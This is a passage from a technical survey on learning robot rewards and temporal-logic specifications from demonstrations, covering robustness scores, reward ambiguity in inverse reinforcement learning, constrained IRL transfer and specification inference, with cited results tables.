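3. A good demonstration's score becomes a reward along its path, rising towards the goal. If a demonstration breaks a safety requirement, only the offending cells receive its negative score.
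4. The algorithm ranks the demonstrations, multiplies each one's rewards by its rank so that better ones count more, and adds them up. Cells that no demonstration visited keep a reward of zero.

The robot then trains by reinforcement learning, where it also receives the robustness of the safety formulas for its path so far. An attempt ends as soon as the robot violates a safety formula. Failed demonstrations are useful in this method because they mark dangerous cells, which none of the demonstrations given to Zhou and Li's learner entered.

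The researchers compared the number of demonstrations their method needed with the number needed by maximum causal entropy IRL, which learns from demonstrations alone:

| Task | Demonstrations for IRL | Demonstrations with formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 5-by-5 grid | 70 | 3 |
| 7-by-7 grid | 150 | 5 |
| Frozen Lake (a grid with holes), 4 by 4 | 150 | 4 |
| Frozen Lake, 8 by 8 | 800 | 5 |
| Mountain car | 10–20 | 2–3 |

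IRL used only optimal demonstrations, while the other method also used bad ones. But the gap mostly reflects the information in the formulas, which already specified the goal, the obstacles and the need for speed. IRL had to infer all this from behaviour. A comparison with a learner that had the same formulas and no demonstrations would have been more informative. On a grid with two goals, IRL failed even with 300 demonstrations, but it assigned rewards to cells and had no memory of which goal the robot had already visited. Wen's product model would have supplied that memory. The researchers also judged the learned rewards by how closely they resembled a "ground truth" reward, but because of reward ambiguity, a reward that looks different can still produce the right behaviour.

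On the 8-by-8 Frozen Lake, the robot also reached the goal on three new maps with the holes moved. It trained again on each map with the formulas active, so this is evidence that the old reward was a usable starting point, but not that it was correct on the new maps.

In the 2021 method, people had to order the requirements by hand. *Learning Performance Graphs From Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2022) infers the order from the demonstrations instead. The algorithm gives higher priority to requirements that people satisfy by a wider margin. In a user study with simulated driving, the inferred orderings matched those of the participants. However, a wide margin can also mean that a requirement was easy to satisfy. For example, someone driving through a very wide yard can stay far from the gravel even if they don't care about avoiding it.

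*Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis, 2023) describes a method that keeps updating the reward using the robot's own best attempts. With five demonstrations per task, a simulated arm placed a cube correctly in 96 of 100 tests and opened a door in all 100, although only four of the cube demonstrations and three of the door demonstrations had succeeded. The arm also learned to push the cube when the target was on the table, which the researchers suggest nobody had demonstrated. Their summary table lists 16 demonstrations for the rival IRL method on both tasks, but the text gives a range of 4 to 16, so the new method may need only slightly fewer demonstrations, or no fewer. The five demonstrations also came from agents trained on an expert-written reward, which people who need this method would rarely have.

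### Correcting a demonstration

Sometimes every demonstration breaks a rule that is easy to state. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) taught a PR-2 robot by remote control to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. They often tipped the cup too early because the distance was hard to see, so they added the rule "Don't tip the cup until you are close to the container".

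Their method does not learn a reward. A neural network produces the settings of a movement primitive, a set of equations that move the robot's hand smoothly towards a goal and shape its path. Training minimises the average squared distance from the demonstration plus a weighted penalty for violating the formula. The penalty uses minima and maxima much as robustness does, but it is zero once the movement satisfies the formula. Training follows the gradient, the direction of change that reduces this total fastest, so the researchers replaced the minima and maxima with smooth approximations.

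They tested four requirements on random two-dimensional curves and then two tasks on the real robot. In the reaching task, the hand also had to avoid a bowl and visit a green cube.

| Requirement | Violation before | Violation after | Imitation error before | Imitation error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an object | 0.0695 | 0.0003 | 0.0046 | 0.0127 |
| Visit two points | 0.1257 | 0.0228 | 0.0035 | 0.0228 |
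| Stay within bounds | 0.0272 | 0.0002 | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
| Stay below a speed | 0.0098 | 0.0090 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |
| Robot: pouring | 0.0833 | 0.0038 | 0.0033 | 0.0293 |
| Robot: reaching | 0.1143 | 0.0104 | 0.0059 | 0.0710 |

Innes and Ramamoorthy write that the violation almost disappeared in all four curve tasks but hardly changed for the speed limit. The new path cut corners, which brought neighbouring points closer together and so lowered the speed, but only a little.

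In another experiment, the network was trained on 100 demonstrations and tested on 20 new inputs. During training, an adversary changed each input by up to 0.01 to provoke a violation. Training this way reduced violation of the constraint to stay within bounds from 0.0022 to 0.0002 on new inputs, but reduced violation of the constraint to avoid an object only from 0.0272 to 0.0192.

In the pouring task, the robot partly satisfied the rule in an unexpected way, by bringing the cup to the container earlier. The rule no longer applied there, so the robot stayed closer to the recorded tipping motion. This was harmless and perhaps sensible, but the published results measure violations of the formula, not how many ducks landed in the container.

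Puranic, Baras and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair*, correct faulty demonstrations before learning starts. For each one, their method searches for the closest trajectory of the same length that satisfies the specification and fits an approximate model of how the robot moves. Either-or choices, such as which two of three goals to visit and when, can make an exact search too slow. A faster version makes each choice in advance by picking the option with the higher robustness.

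The robot then gets a bonus for moving closer to the repaired paths and loses it when it moves away. In simulated tasks of reaching goals while avoiding obstacles, the method did at least as well as expert-designed rewards and led to fewer collisions. A bonus of this form doesn't change which policies are best, so the demonstrations only speed up the search and can't add preferences that the formula doesn't specify.

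### Rewarding progress through an automaton

Li and colleagues gave their Baxter arm an automaton-based reward, which at every step equals the robustness of the condition for leaving the current memory state. The arm counts as having reached a disk when it is within 5 centimetres. While moving to the red disk, it receives −0.25 at a distance of 30 centimetres and 0.02 at 3 centimetres. Once it reaches the red disk, the automaton changes state and the reward depends on the distance to the green disk. If the arm can reach the disks in any order, the reward depends only on the nearest remaining disk, because "or" takes the maximum.

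Training also included a term for copying the demonstrations, and the term's weight fell from 0.8 to 0.1. The demonstrations made learning faster and more consistent but had little effect on the final policy's performance. In the ordered task, the policy took 36.5 steps on average with demonstrations and 35.7 without.

With a hand-written reward, the arm used nearly all of its 100 permitted steps. That reward measured almost the same distances, but the policy trained on it had no information about which disks the arm had already visited. The comparison is therefore better evidence about memory than about graded scores. Li and colleagues also attribute most of the speed-up to the automaton. Training could start in any memory state, so the arm could practise reaching the last disk before it had learned to reach the first.

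### What the score distorts

The minimum depends only on the worst moment. Clearances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 metres have the same robustness as 0.3 metres throughout, so a learner can't raise its robustness by improving the other moments. Averaging would count every moment, but it can hide a violation, since margins of 0.6, −0.1 and 0.6 average about 0.37.

Smoothing spreads the gradient across more moments but makes the score less accurate. One common formula replaces the minimum with −γ ln Σ exp(−margin/γ), where γ sets the amount of smoothing. For the margins 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, γ = 0.1 gives 0.087, and the worst moment has about 88% of the influence on the gradient, while the first has about 12%. With γ = 0.5 the result is −0.26, which wrongly indicates a violation. With "eventually", smoothing makes the score too high, so a robot that just misses the goal can appear to succeed. Kapoor, Mizuta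 and colleagues (2025), in *STLCG++*, note that people commonly reduce the smoothing during training.

The STLCG++ software library computes robustness and its gradient for all time steps at once, which is faster on long trajectories. It also computes gradients for the time bounds, so an optimiser can adjust a deadline as well as a path. It assumes evenly spaced samples, while GradSTL accepts any spacing. Chevallier and colleagues used a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that GradSTL's gradient is correct. They also proved that, as the smoothing goes to zero, a positive robustness value guarantees that the trajectory satisfies the formula, and a negative value guarantees that it violates the formula. They generated the code automatically from the verified definitions.

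In one example, a formula required a simulated medical robot to fetch medicine, take it to a patient and return to its dock within 50 seconds, without hitting furniture or exceeding a speed limit. The optimiser started from straight lines through the furniture and found a path that satisfied the formula without using any demonstrations.

Scores from differentiable tools can still depend on the choice of units. Suppose a robot has a clearance margin of 0.1 metres and a speed margin of 0.3 metres per second. The score is the smaller number, 0.1, so clearance determines it. If the designer measures clearance in centimetres, its margin becomes 10 and speed determines the score instead. GradSTL's rule for "always" includes elapsed time in the same minimum as the margins, so the size of the result can also depend on the unit of time.

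Puranic and his co-authors rescale robustness values to a common range before combining them. The 2023 method requires designers to know each requirement's range in advance, and the chosen range also acts as a weight. A margin of 0.1 metres becomes 0.1 on a scale of 1 metre but 0.01 on a scale of 10 metres. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) learns from preferences using a logic with explicit weights, which at least makes the weighting visible.

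Adding up scores also lets a large margin on one requirement compensate for a violation of another. In 2023, Puranic and colleagues therefore subtracted from the total λ times the sum of the differences between all pairs of scores, with λ between 0 and 1. This favours scores of 2, 1 and 1 over 3, 0 and 1, which have the same total. But a robot that fails all three requirements by 1 gets −3 with no deduction, while one that scores 2, −1 and −1 gets −6λ. If λ is above 0.5, the robot that fails all three scores higher.

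A correctly calculated score can favour worse behaviour. Suppose the road in the yard passes 0.3 metres from the gravel and a long detour stays 5 metres away. Under the rule "always more than 0.2 metres", the road scores 0.1 and the detour 4.8, although the extra distance does not protect the wheels any better. Adding a formula for speed helps, but the designer then has to weigh metres against seconds. Innes and Ramamoorthy's penalty avoids this because it is zero whenever the robot obeys the rule. The road and the detour therefore score the same, and the robot has to choose between them based on the demonstrations.

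## Does a specification shrink the set of plausible rewards?

A formula that restricts what a robot may do can widen the range of rewards that explain a person's demonstrations. Suppose the delivery yard has a rule against driving on gravel, and the driver obeys it. If there were no rule, a learner could infer from their drive along the road that w, the extra penalty per gravel cell, is above −1/3. But under the rule, even someone who loves driving on gravel would take the road, so a learner that knows about the rule can't rule out any value of w.

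To see what a formula settles, it helps to keep three sets apart:

- The behaviours that the formula allows. "No gravel until goal" excludes the gravel route on both maps.
- The rewards that fit the demonstrations. These are all w above −1/3 if the person was free to choose a route, and all w if they were following the rule.
- The behaviours that those rewards produce in a new environment. On the new map, they all lead to the road if the robot follows the rule too. If it doesn't, every w below 2/3 leads to the gravel.

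A larger set of rewards does harm only if the rewards in it lead to different behaviour in the new environment.

### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

Some of the ambiguity has nothing to do with formulas. A designer can give the robot points for entering a state and take them back when it leaves, and the best policy stays the same. This kind of change is known as potential shaping. Skalse and colleagues write it as

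R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the present state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The potential Φ can be any function of the state that is zero wherever the task ends. Over a whole trajectory, the potentials of all later states cancel out, and only −Φ(start) remains. All trajectories from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount.

For example, take reward A in the yard, without discounting, and set Φ to −10 for the first gravel cell and 0 everywhere else. The robot loses 10 extra points when it enters that cell and regains them when it leaves. The gravel route on the training map therefore still has a return of −6, although someone who inspected the reward might think that it penalises gravel.

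Cao and colleagues proved that there is no other ambiguity if the demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy and the learner knows their policy π exactly. The rewards that fit are

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state),

where β sets the weight of entropy and v can be any function of the state. They also give a simple way to count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. A map with 36 cells and 4 actions has 144 reward numbers, and 36 of them stay open however many demonstrations there are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result beyond finite models, to settings that include continuous states such as joint angles.

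A perfect optimiser reveals even less about the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that its demonstrations show which action is best but not by how much. A noisy demonstrator's mistakes are informative because mistakes that lose more reward are rarer.

Potential shaping is harmless as long as a matching bonus cancels each penalty. But a learned reward often attaches points to states and actions, so whether they cancel depends on where each action leads. Suppose the 10-point penalty is attached to "turn left at the gate", because that used to lead to the first gravel cell, and the matching bonus is attached to the actions available in that cell. If someone moves the fence so that turning left leads to the road, the robot loses 10 points and never gets them back. If a different action now leads to the gravel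 cell, the robot gains 10 points there without having lost any first.

Rewards that depend on the next state are even more fragile. If an action leads to road or gravel with equal probability, the demonstrations depend only on the average of the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues show that when such a reward is used in a new environment, its expected value can be anything for every state-action pair whose transition probabilities have changed.

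### What a binding constraint adds

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the case where the demonstrator must also obey constraints. Each constraint assigns a cost Ψ to every state and action, and the expected discounted total must not exceed a limit. The demonstrator maximises reward plus entropy within these limits. A constraint is active, or binding, if the demonstrator's expected discounted total equals its limit.

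Their smallest example has one state and two actions. The true rewards are 0 for the first action and 2 for the second, and a cap limits the probability of the second action to 3/4. Without the cap, the expert would choose the second action with probability e²/(1 + e²), or about 88%. With the cap, it chooses the second action with probability 3/4.

A learner that ignores the cap treats these as free choices. It infers from the odds of 3 to 1 that the reward gap is exactly ln 3, or about 1.10, when the true gap is 2. A learner that accounts for the cap can conclude only that the gap is at least 1.10, because the expert would play the second action less than 3/4 of the time if the gap were smaller, but would still stop at 3/4 if it were larger. This makes the set of possible rewards much bigger, but the set now contains the true gap.

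Their general theorem has the same form. With this kind of noise, the rewards that fit the demonstrations are

β log π + potential shaping + c₁Ψ₁ + c₂Ψ₂ + …, with every c ≥ 0,

where the Ψs are the costs of the binding constraints. Mathematicians call the set of all such non-negative combinations a cone. In the example, Ψ is 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, so adding cΨ makes the capped action more attractive without changing what the expert does. Constraints that don't bind add nothing. Under noise models that let a demonstrator avoid some actions completely, the rewards of those unused actions can also be arbitrarily low.

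Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the learned reward can absorb the constraint in the original setting, because the constrained expert behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward is reduced by a suitable penalty per unit of constraint cost. In the example, this penalty is 2 − 1.10 = 0.90. But the right penalty depends on the cap, and for a cap of 60% it would have to be about 1.59.

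The equivalence also needs the entropy term. Suppose there is no entropy term, the rewards are 0 and 1, and the cap is again 3/4. The right penalty is then 1, which makes the two actions equally good. A robot that maximises this adjusted reward could choose the second action every time and break the cap.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask the same question about inferred constraints in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A separate constraint makes the optimisation considerably more complex, and they report a trade-off between reducing this complexity and generalising well.

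### What transfer requires

These rewards lead to different behavior when the cap changes. The table gives the probability that each learner takes the second action if it uses its inferred reward under a new cap.

| New cap | True expert | Learner that ignored the cap (gap 1.10) | Learner that knew the cap (gap at least 1.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% (original) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
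| 80% | 80% | 75% | 75% to 80% |
| None | 88% | 75% | 75% to almost 100% |

A tighter cap causes no trouble, because every candidate reward still pushes the robot up to the limit. Under a looser cap, the candidates can favor different behavior. The learner that knew the cap at least has the correct reward among its candidates.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version. They count a reward as transferable only if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same behaviour under all the new conditions. If these conditions include all small changes to the transition probabilities and all possible constraint limits, transfer is possible if and only if the demonstrations determine the reward up to an added constant. Adding a constant to every reward never changes the best policy, but the other two sources of ambiguity can. Differences within the cone affect behaviour when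 the limits are so loose that the constraint never binds. For potential shaping, the proof constructs two small changes to the dynamics such that every shaping term except a constant affects behaviour under at least one of them. If the form of the reward is unrestricted, demonstrations from a single environment with more than one state never determine the reward up to a constant.

One solution is to restrict the reward in advance to a weighted sum of chosen features. Let F be the matrix whose columns are these features. Let K be the matrix whose columns generate every potential shaping term, together with the constraint costs. If

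rank [F, K] = rank F + rank K,

the demonstrations determine the reward exactly. In words, the condition requires that no reward built from the features, apart from zero, is also a mixture of potential shaping and constraint costs. A program can check this if it knows the transition probabilities and the constraints. The true reward also has to be one that the features can express, which no program can check.

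No choice of features satisfies the condition in the two-action example, because every possible reward is a constant plus a multiple of the capped action's cost. The condition can hold if there is a third action without a cap. The expert's odds of choosing one uncapped action over the other then reveal the difference between their rewards, whatever the capped action's reward is. In the yard example, the condition fails if the reward has a feature that counts gravel cells and the constraint limits the same count. Demonstrations by someone following a binding rule about gravel can't show how much that person minds gravel.

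Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory on a simulated grid with 36 cells. Two cells had a reward of 0.5 and the rest had none, and an agent could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two rectangular areas. The learners received the expert's exact visit frequencies, so limited data did not affect the results. One set of features covered only the 20 boundary cells and met the rank condition, while the other covered all 36 cells and did not. The table shows how much each learner lost in the expert's objective, first with the constraints in force and then without them.

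| Learner | Features | Loss with constraints | Loss without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | 20 boundary cells | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| Knows the constraints | All 36 cells | practically 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the constraints | 20 boundary cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints | All 36 cells | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The last row clearly shows a reward that looks good where it was learned and fails elsewhere. With 36 features, the learner could imitate the constraints through penalties, and those penalties stayed in the reward after the constraints were removed. The result in the second row is better than the theory guarantees. Many rewards fitted the demonstrations there, and the algorithm happened to return one close to the true reward. However, the experiment changed only the limits and kept the same grid and dynamics.

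In a second experiment, the learners received between 10 and 10,000 sampled trajectories. With more trajectories, those that knew the constraints came closer to the expert's policy. The accuracy of the learned reward depended more on whether the learner limited the sum of the absolute weights, which favours rewards that are zero in most cells. This limit gave much better rewards with or without knowledge of the constraints. The true reward was zero almost everywhere, so favouring such rewards suited this experiment.

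### Using demonstrations from other environments

Demonstrations from other settings can reduce the ambiguity without restricting the reward. When the constraint causes the ambiguity, the most direct approach is to collect demonstrations without it. An expert acting without the cap chooses the second action 88% of the time, which reveals the gap of 2. On a real site, this may mean asking someone to drive where the rule forbids it, so a simulator is the obvious place to collect these demonstrations.

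To resolve ambiguity due to potential shaping, the environments have to differ in how actions lead to new states. In theory, two environments are enough if the only shaping terms they share are constants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this condition is not enough with a finite number of demonstrations. In their counterexample, the two environments meet the condition, but the expert's actions have almost no influence on the next state. The demonstrations then hardly depend on the reward, and even the true reward with its sign reversed fits them almost perfectly. This reversed reward does badly in a third environment, where actions matter.

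They replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the two environments are. In a simulated grid with wind, they gave the learner demonstrations from one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, and tested the learned reward in a south wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different and the reward more transferable. They used between a thousand and a million demonstrations per expert, far more than a person could give a robot. They also found that a reward learned from one expert still works approximately in environments whose dynamics are close enough to the original.

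In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration. It picks the one expected to give the most information about parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In a set of 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations chosen this way were as good as 100 collected by going through the mazes in turn. The learner often picked unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, the expert wanders evenly among the open cells, which shows that those cells are all worth the same.

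Villin and colleagues learned rewards from 100 demonstrations in a varied set of random environments, then tested them in 1,000 new environments. The worst-case loss was 0.126 for the version that chose environments from the start, 0.196 for rotating through the environments, and 0.244 for using a single environment. They also proved that more data can't reduce one part of the error. If a new environment depends on an aspect of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, only a wider choice of environments helps.

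When no such demonstrations are available, the learner has to pick from the rewards that remain. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish methods that pick any reward that fits, methods that guard against the worst one, and methods that minimise the average loss. They favour averaging, but the set of rewards is unbounded, so someone has to decide where to cut it off. Suppose the learner in the yard gives equal weight to every w from −1/3 up to some maximum. On the new map, it takes the road if the maximum is above 5/3 and the gravel if it is below. The demonstration doesn't show what the maximum should be. While a formula that excludes gravel applies, nobody has to choose one.

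### From a formula to a constraint

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem concerns costs that add up over time, and their paper does not discuss temporal logic. The following link to LTL is an inference from their result and from the product model, and they do not prove it themselves. Take "no gravel until goal" with a required probability of 0.9:

1. Build the product model from the map and the formula's automaton.
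2. Set the constraint cost to −1 for the move from "under way" to "done", and to 0 for every other move. If a move has an uncertain result, use its expected cost.
3. The automaton can make this move only once, and never after "spoiled". The expected total cost is therefore minus the probability that the robot satisfies the formula.
4. Require this total to be at most −0.9.

The formula is now an ordinary constraint, and the theorem describes what happens when it binds. The cone consists of rewards that give the robot less and less for satisfying the formula. A learner therefore can't tell whether a person would break the rule slightly more often if they could, or all the time.

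In the yard, a noisy driver with reward A would take the gravel on the training map about 12% of the time. If the rule limits this to 10%, the driver takes it exactly 10% of the time. A learner that ignores the rule infers that w is about 0.03, while one that knows the rule can conclude only that w is at most 0.03. On the new map, all these rewards produce the same 10% of gravel drives if the rule still applies. If it doesn't, the share ranges from 87% to almost 100%. A driver with reward B never gets near the limit, so the rule adds no ambiguity in this case.

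One weakness of the translation is that the theorem discounts later costs, so a late arrival counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a robot that always arrives after 20 steps scores only 0.82 and fails the requirement of 0.9. Djeumou and colleagues avoided this by using undiscounted visit counts for the formula. The theorem should also hold for tasks with a fixed number of steps, where the probability of success is still linear in those counts.

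The theorem also assumes that some policy can do better than the constraint requires, which is impossible when a formula must hold with certainty. The designer can instead remove the forbidden actions from the model, but then the demonstrations contain no information about the rewards for those actions. This happens with the absolute site rule, where every w fits.

The added ambiguity does no harm if the same formula stays in force and still excludes the behaviour on which the candidate rewards disagree. It matters if someone drops the formula, lowers the required probability, or uses the reward where the formula no longer binds. A formula can stop binding without being changed. For example, "no gravel until goal" allows gravel once the robot has arrived. If the learner has settled on w = −5, which fits demonstrations under an absolute rule, each gravel cell is then worth +4 points. If the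 task doesn't end at the goal, the robot will deliver its parcel, drive onto the gravel and stay there without violating the formula.

### Limiting the policy or limiting the reward

Djeumou's threshold limits the policy, like the constraints above, but the extra term in Wen and colleagues' objective changes the reward itself. That term can shrink the set of plausible rewards only where the demonstrations have not already done so. If the robot plans perfectly and the driver was free to choose, the term adds nothing on the training map. If the designer also applies the formula to the new map, w has to be above 2/3, and the formula replaces a demonstration there. This probably explains much of Wen's result on the grid, where the extra term covered every starting cell and the demonstrations covered only one.

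The reward then keeps the robot off the gravel on both maps, even if someone later removes the formula. But it may still be wrong about the driver's preferences. If the driver was in a hurry and stayed on the road only because of the rule, their true w is 0, and the learner has mistaken a site rule for a personal preference.

A designer can also use the specification to limit the form of the reward. If gravel matters only because of the rule, the designer can leave it out of the reward features and rely on the formula to handle it. This removes the overlap that violated the rank condition in the yard, and the demonstrations may then determine the remaining weights. But if the driver also dislikes gravel for its own sake, leaving it out will distort those weights.

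Another option is to let the reward depend only on the automaton's moves, as in a simple reward machine. On the 36-cell map with 4 actions and three memory states, an unrestricted reward has 432 numbers, and 108 of them remain undetermined even without a binding constraint. A reward machine might need only three numbers: one for each step under way, one for reaching "done" and one for reaching "spoiled". Even these can be ambiguous, because if every drive ends in either "done" or "spoiled", adding the same bonus to both does not change which drives are preferred.

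A written formula is also easier to reuse across robots than a constraint learned from demonstrations. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that such learning tends to recover both the failure states and the states from which failure is no longer avoidable. For a robot that needs a metre to stop, these include driving at full speed towards gravel half a metre away. The learned constraint therefore depends on the robot's braking distance, so it will be too strict for a robot with better brakes and too lax for one with worse. A formula can use the condition "on gravel", which means the same for every robot, and each robot's planner can work out its own braking distance.

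## Can the specification itself be inferred from demonstrations?

A written formula carries over well from one robot to another, but it has to be obtained first. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two main ways to do this. People can write the formula directly or through an easier-to-use interface such as structured English, or software can learn it from examples of good behaviour, sometimes with bad examples as well.

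### Why infer a formula and not a reward?

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. The robot has to reach a charging tile without touching lava, and if it steps in water, it has to dry off on a drying tile before charging. A reward that depends only on the current tile can't express the drying rule, because a charging tile is good for a dry robot and bad for a wet one. Adding the robot's whole history to its state would solve this, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with time.

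Formulas are also easier to combine than rewards. If one reward gives 10 points for charging and another subtracts 5 for charging while wet, their sum still gives the robot 5 points for charging while wet. A designer can join two formulas with "and" so that the robot has to satisfy both. People can also read a formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, cite critics of IRL who say that human instructors find learned reward functions hard to understand and correct.

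However, a true-or-false formula can't directly express a goal like "run as fast as possible". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reply that a designer can often rephrase such goals. For example, if a runner risks losing the race at every step, the goal "win the race" already gives them a reason to hurry.

### Scoring a formula against random behaviour

Any set of demonstrations satisfies a huge number of formulas, including the useless formula "true". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore ask how much more often the demonstrators satisfy a formula than a robot acting at random would. Let r be the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy the formula in the given environment, and let s be the probability that the demonstrator satisfies it. The score follows in four steps:

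1. Random actions give every possible trajectory some probability. The trajectories that satisfy the formula have a total probability of r, and the others have 1 − r.
2. The demonstrator's totals are s and 1 − s. By the maximum entropy principle, the model assumes nothing else about them. It multiplies the random probability of every satisfying trajectory by s/r, and that of every violating trajectory by (1 − s)/(1 − r).
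3. The probability of a set of demonstrations is the product of these terms. The random probabilities are the same whichever formula is under test, so they drop out of the comparison.
4. Nobody knows s, so the algorithm uses the share of demonstrations that satisfy the formula.

For N demonstrations, the score is then

exp(N × [s ln(s/r) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − r))]).

The bracketed term is the information gain, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It has the same value for a formula and its negation, so the algorithm also rejects any formula that the demonstrators satisfy less often than random actions do.

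Here are some scores for five demonstrations:

| Random actions satisfy the formula | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 5 | 32 |
| 50% | 4 of 5 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 5 of 5 | 3.2 million |
| 5% | 4 of 5 | about 13,800 |

When all five demonstrations satisfy a formula, its score is (1/r)⁵. The stricter formula then scores 100,000 times higher than the looser one. It still scores higher if one of the five demonstrations violates it.

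This preference for strict formulas is useful because it eliminates "true" and other nearly empty formulas, but it can also make the algorithm mistake a coincidence for part of the task. Suppose the looser formula is "no gravel until goal", and all five drivers also happened to pass a lamp post on its left. If random driving satisfies both conditions only 5% of the time, the algorithm infers that the side of the lamp post is part of the task. To reverse this, a designer would need a prior that makes the simpler rule more than 100,000 times as probable as the stricter one.

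Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that, in general, if one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter formula never scores lower. The best possible formula is therefore "do exactly what one of these five recordings does". In practice, the learner avoids choosing it only because it isn't among the candidates. The learner's ability to generalise therefore comes from the list of candidates, not the score.

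### Lava and the missing charger

The researchers used the coloured grid to show how a learned reward can fail. They took out the water and the drying tiles and ran maximum entropy IRL, with features for lava, charging tiles and being wet. With a discount factor of 0.69 per step, the learned reward led the robot safely to a charger. When they removed the charging tile in the top left corner, the same reward led the robot through lava.

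This happens because the reward only gives lava a penalty, which the robot accepts if the alternative is worse. Suppose charging earns 10 points, stepping on lava loses 1, and the discount factor is 0.69. A charger 4 steps away, with lava on the second step, is worth 10 × 0.69⁴ − 0.69², or about 1.8 points. A safe detour of 10 steps is worth only about 0.2. On the original map a safe charger was close by, so the demonstrations never showed whether the penalty was large enough. A different discount factor could prevent the failure, but someone would have to notice the problem and choose one.

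In the main experiment, the robot already had the rule "reach a charger and never touch lava", and a person gave five demonstrations to convey the drying rule. The candidate formulas came from a small grammar that combined the four tile colours with "always in the past", "at least once in the past" and "since". The grammar produced 930 formulas, some of them absurd, such as one that required the robot to be wet before it entered lava.

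Computing r is slow because it requires counting trajectories. To compute it less often, the algorithm orders the candidate formulas by implication and starts with the strictest. If no more demonstrations satisfy a looser formula than a stricter one, the looser formula can't score higher, so the algorithm skips it. It computed r 172 times instead of 930 and took about 95 seconds. It selected exactly the intended rule, which is that a robot that has been in water must stand on a drying tile, and not touch water again, before it charges.

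A planner can join this rule to the existing one with "and". The robot then can't accept lava in exchange for anything else, so if it loses a charger, it changes its route but still obeys the rule. However, the researchers had written the lava rule by hand, while IRL had to infer the penalty for lava from recordings. The example therefore demonstrates the advantage of strict rules over penalties, and is weaker evidence about inferred formulas. The experiment does show that five demonstrations can be enough to find a rule about history, at least if the rule is one of 930 candidates.

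One weakness of the score is that it treats the demonstrator as choosing whole trajectories, including how uncertain moves turn out. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019) avoids this by using causal entropy. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) also uses causal entropy, and measures how surprising the demonstrations would be if the demonstrator were attempting each candidate task.

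### Preferring short formulas

Kasenberg and Scheutz also compare demonstrators with random behaviour, but they replace the pass-or-fail test with a violation cost. This is the smallest number of time steps to delete from a trajectory so that the rest satisfies the formula, with later steps counting for less. Under the rule "always on the road", a drive that is on gravel for one time step needs one deletion, and a drive entirely on gravel needs all its steps deleted. Their algorithm looks for formulas that have few symbols and give the demonstrators a far lower violation cost than random behaviour. It uses genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best formulas found so far. They restricted the search to formulas that begin with "always".

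Their smaller test, SlimChance, has a good state and a bad state. The action "try" leads to the good state 1% of the time, and the other action never does. The demonstrator wants "always good" and tries at every step, but reaches the good state only once in three ten-step recordings. When the algorithm used only the states that occurred, 18 of 20 runs returned "always false", a formula that nothing can satisfy. When it used the demonstrator's actions, all 20 runs found "always good". The score of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues would fail here too, because none of the recordings satisfies the true formula.

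In the larger test, a vacuum cleaner with a weak battery was supposed to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The environment was deterministic, so the three demonstrations were identical. In all 20 runs, the algorithm returned "the room is clean again and again" instead of the true formula, because it is shorter and has a slightly better violation cost. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, since they lead to identical trajectories.

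They do so in that room, but in a home where a person also sweeps, the short formula would let the robot wait for that person, while the true one would make it vacuum. This is the reward ambiguity problem with formulas in place of numbers. The search was also slow, taking about 9 hours for a run with only 77 states. The researchers acknowledge that IRL could probably have recovered a suitable reward in both tests, and faster.

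### Adding a prior over tasks

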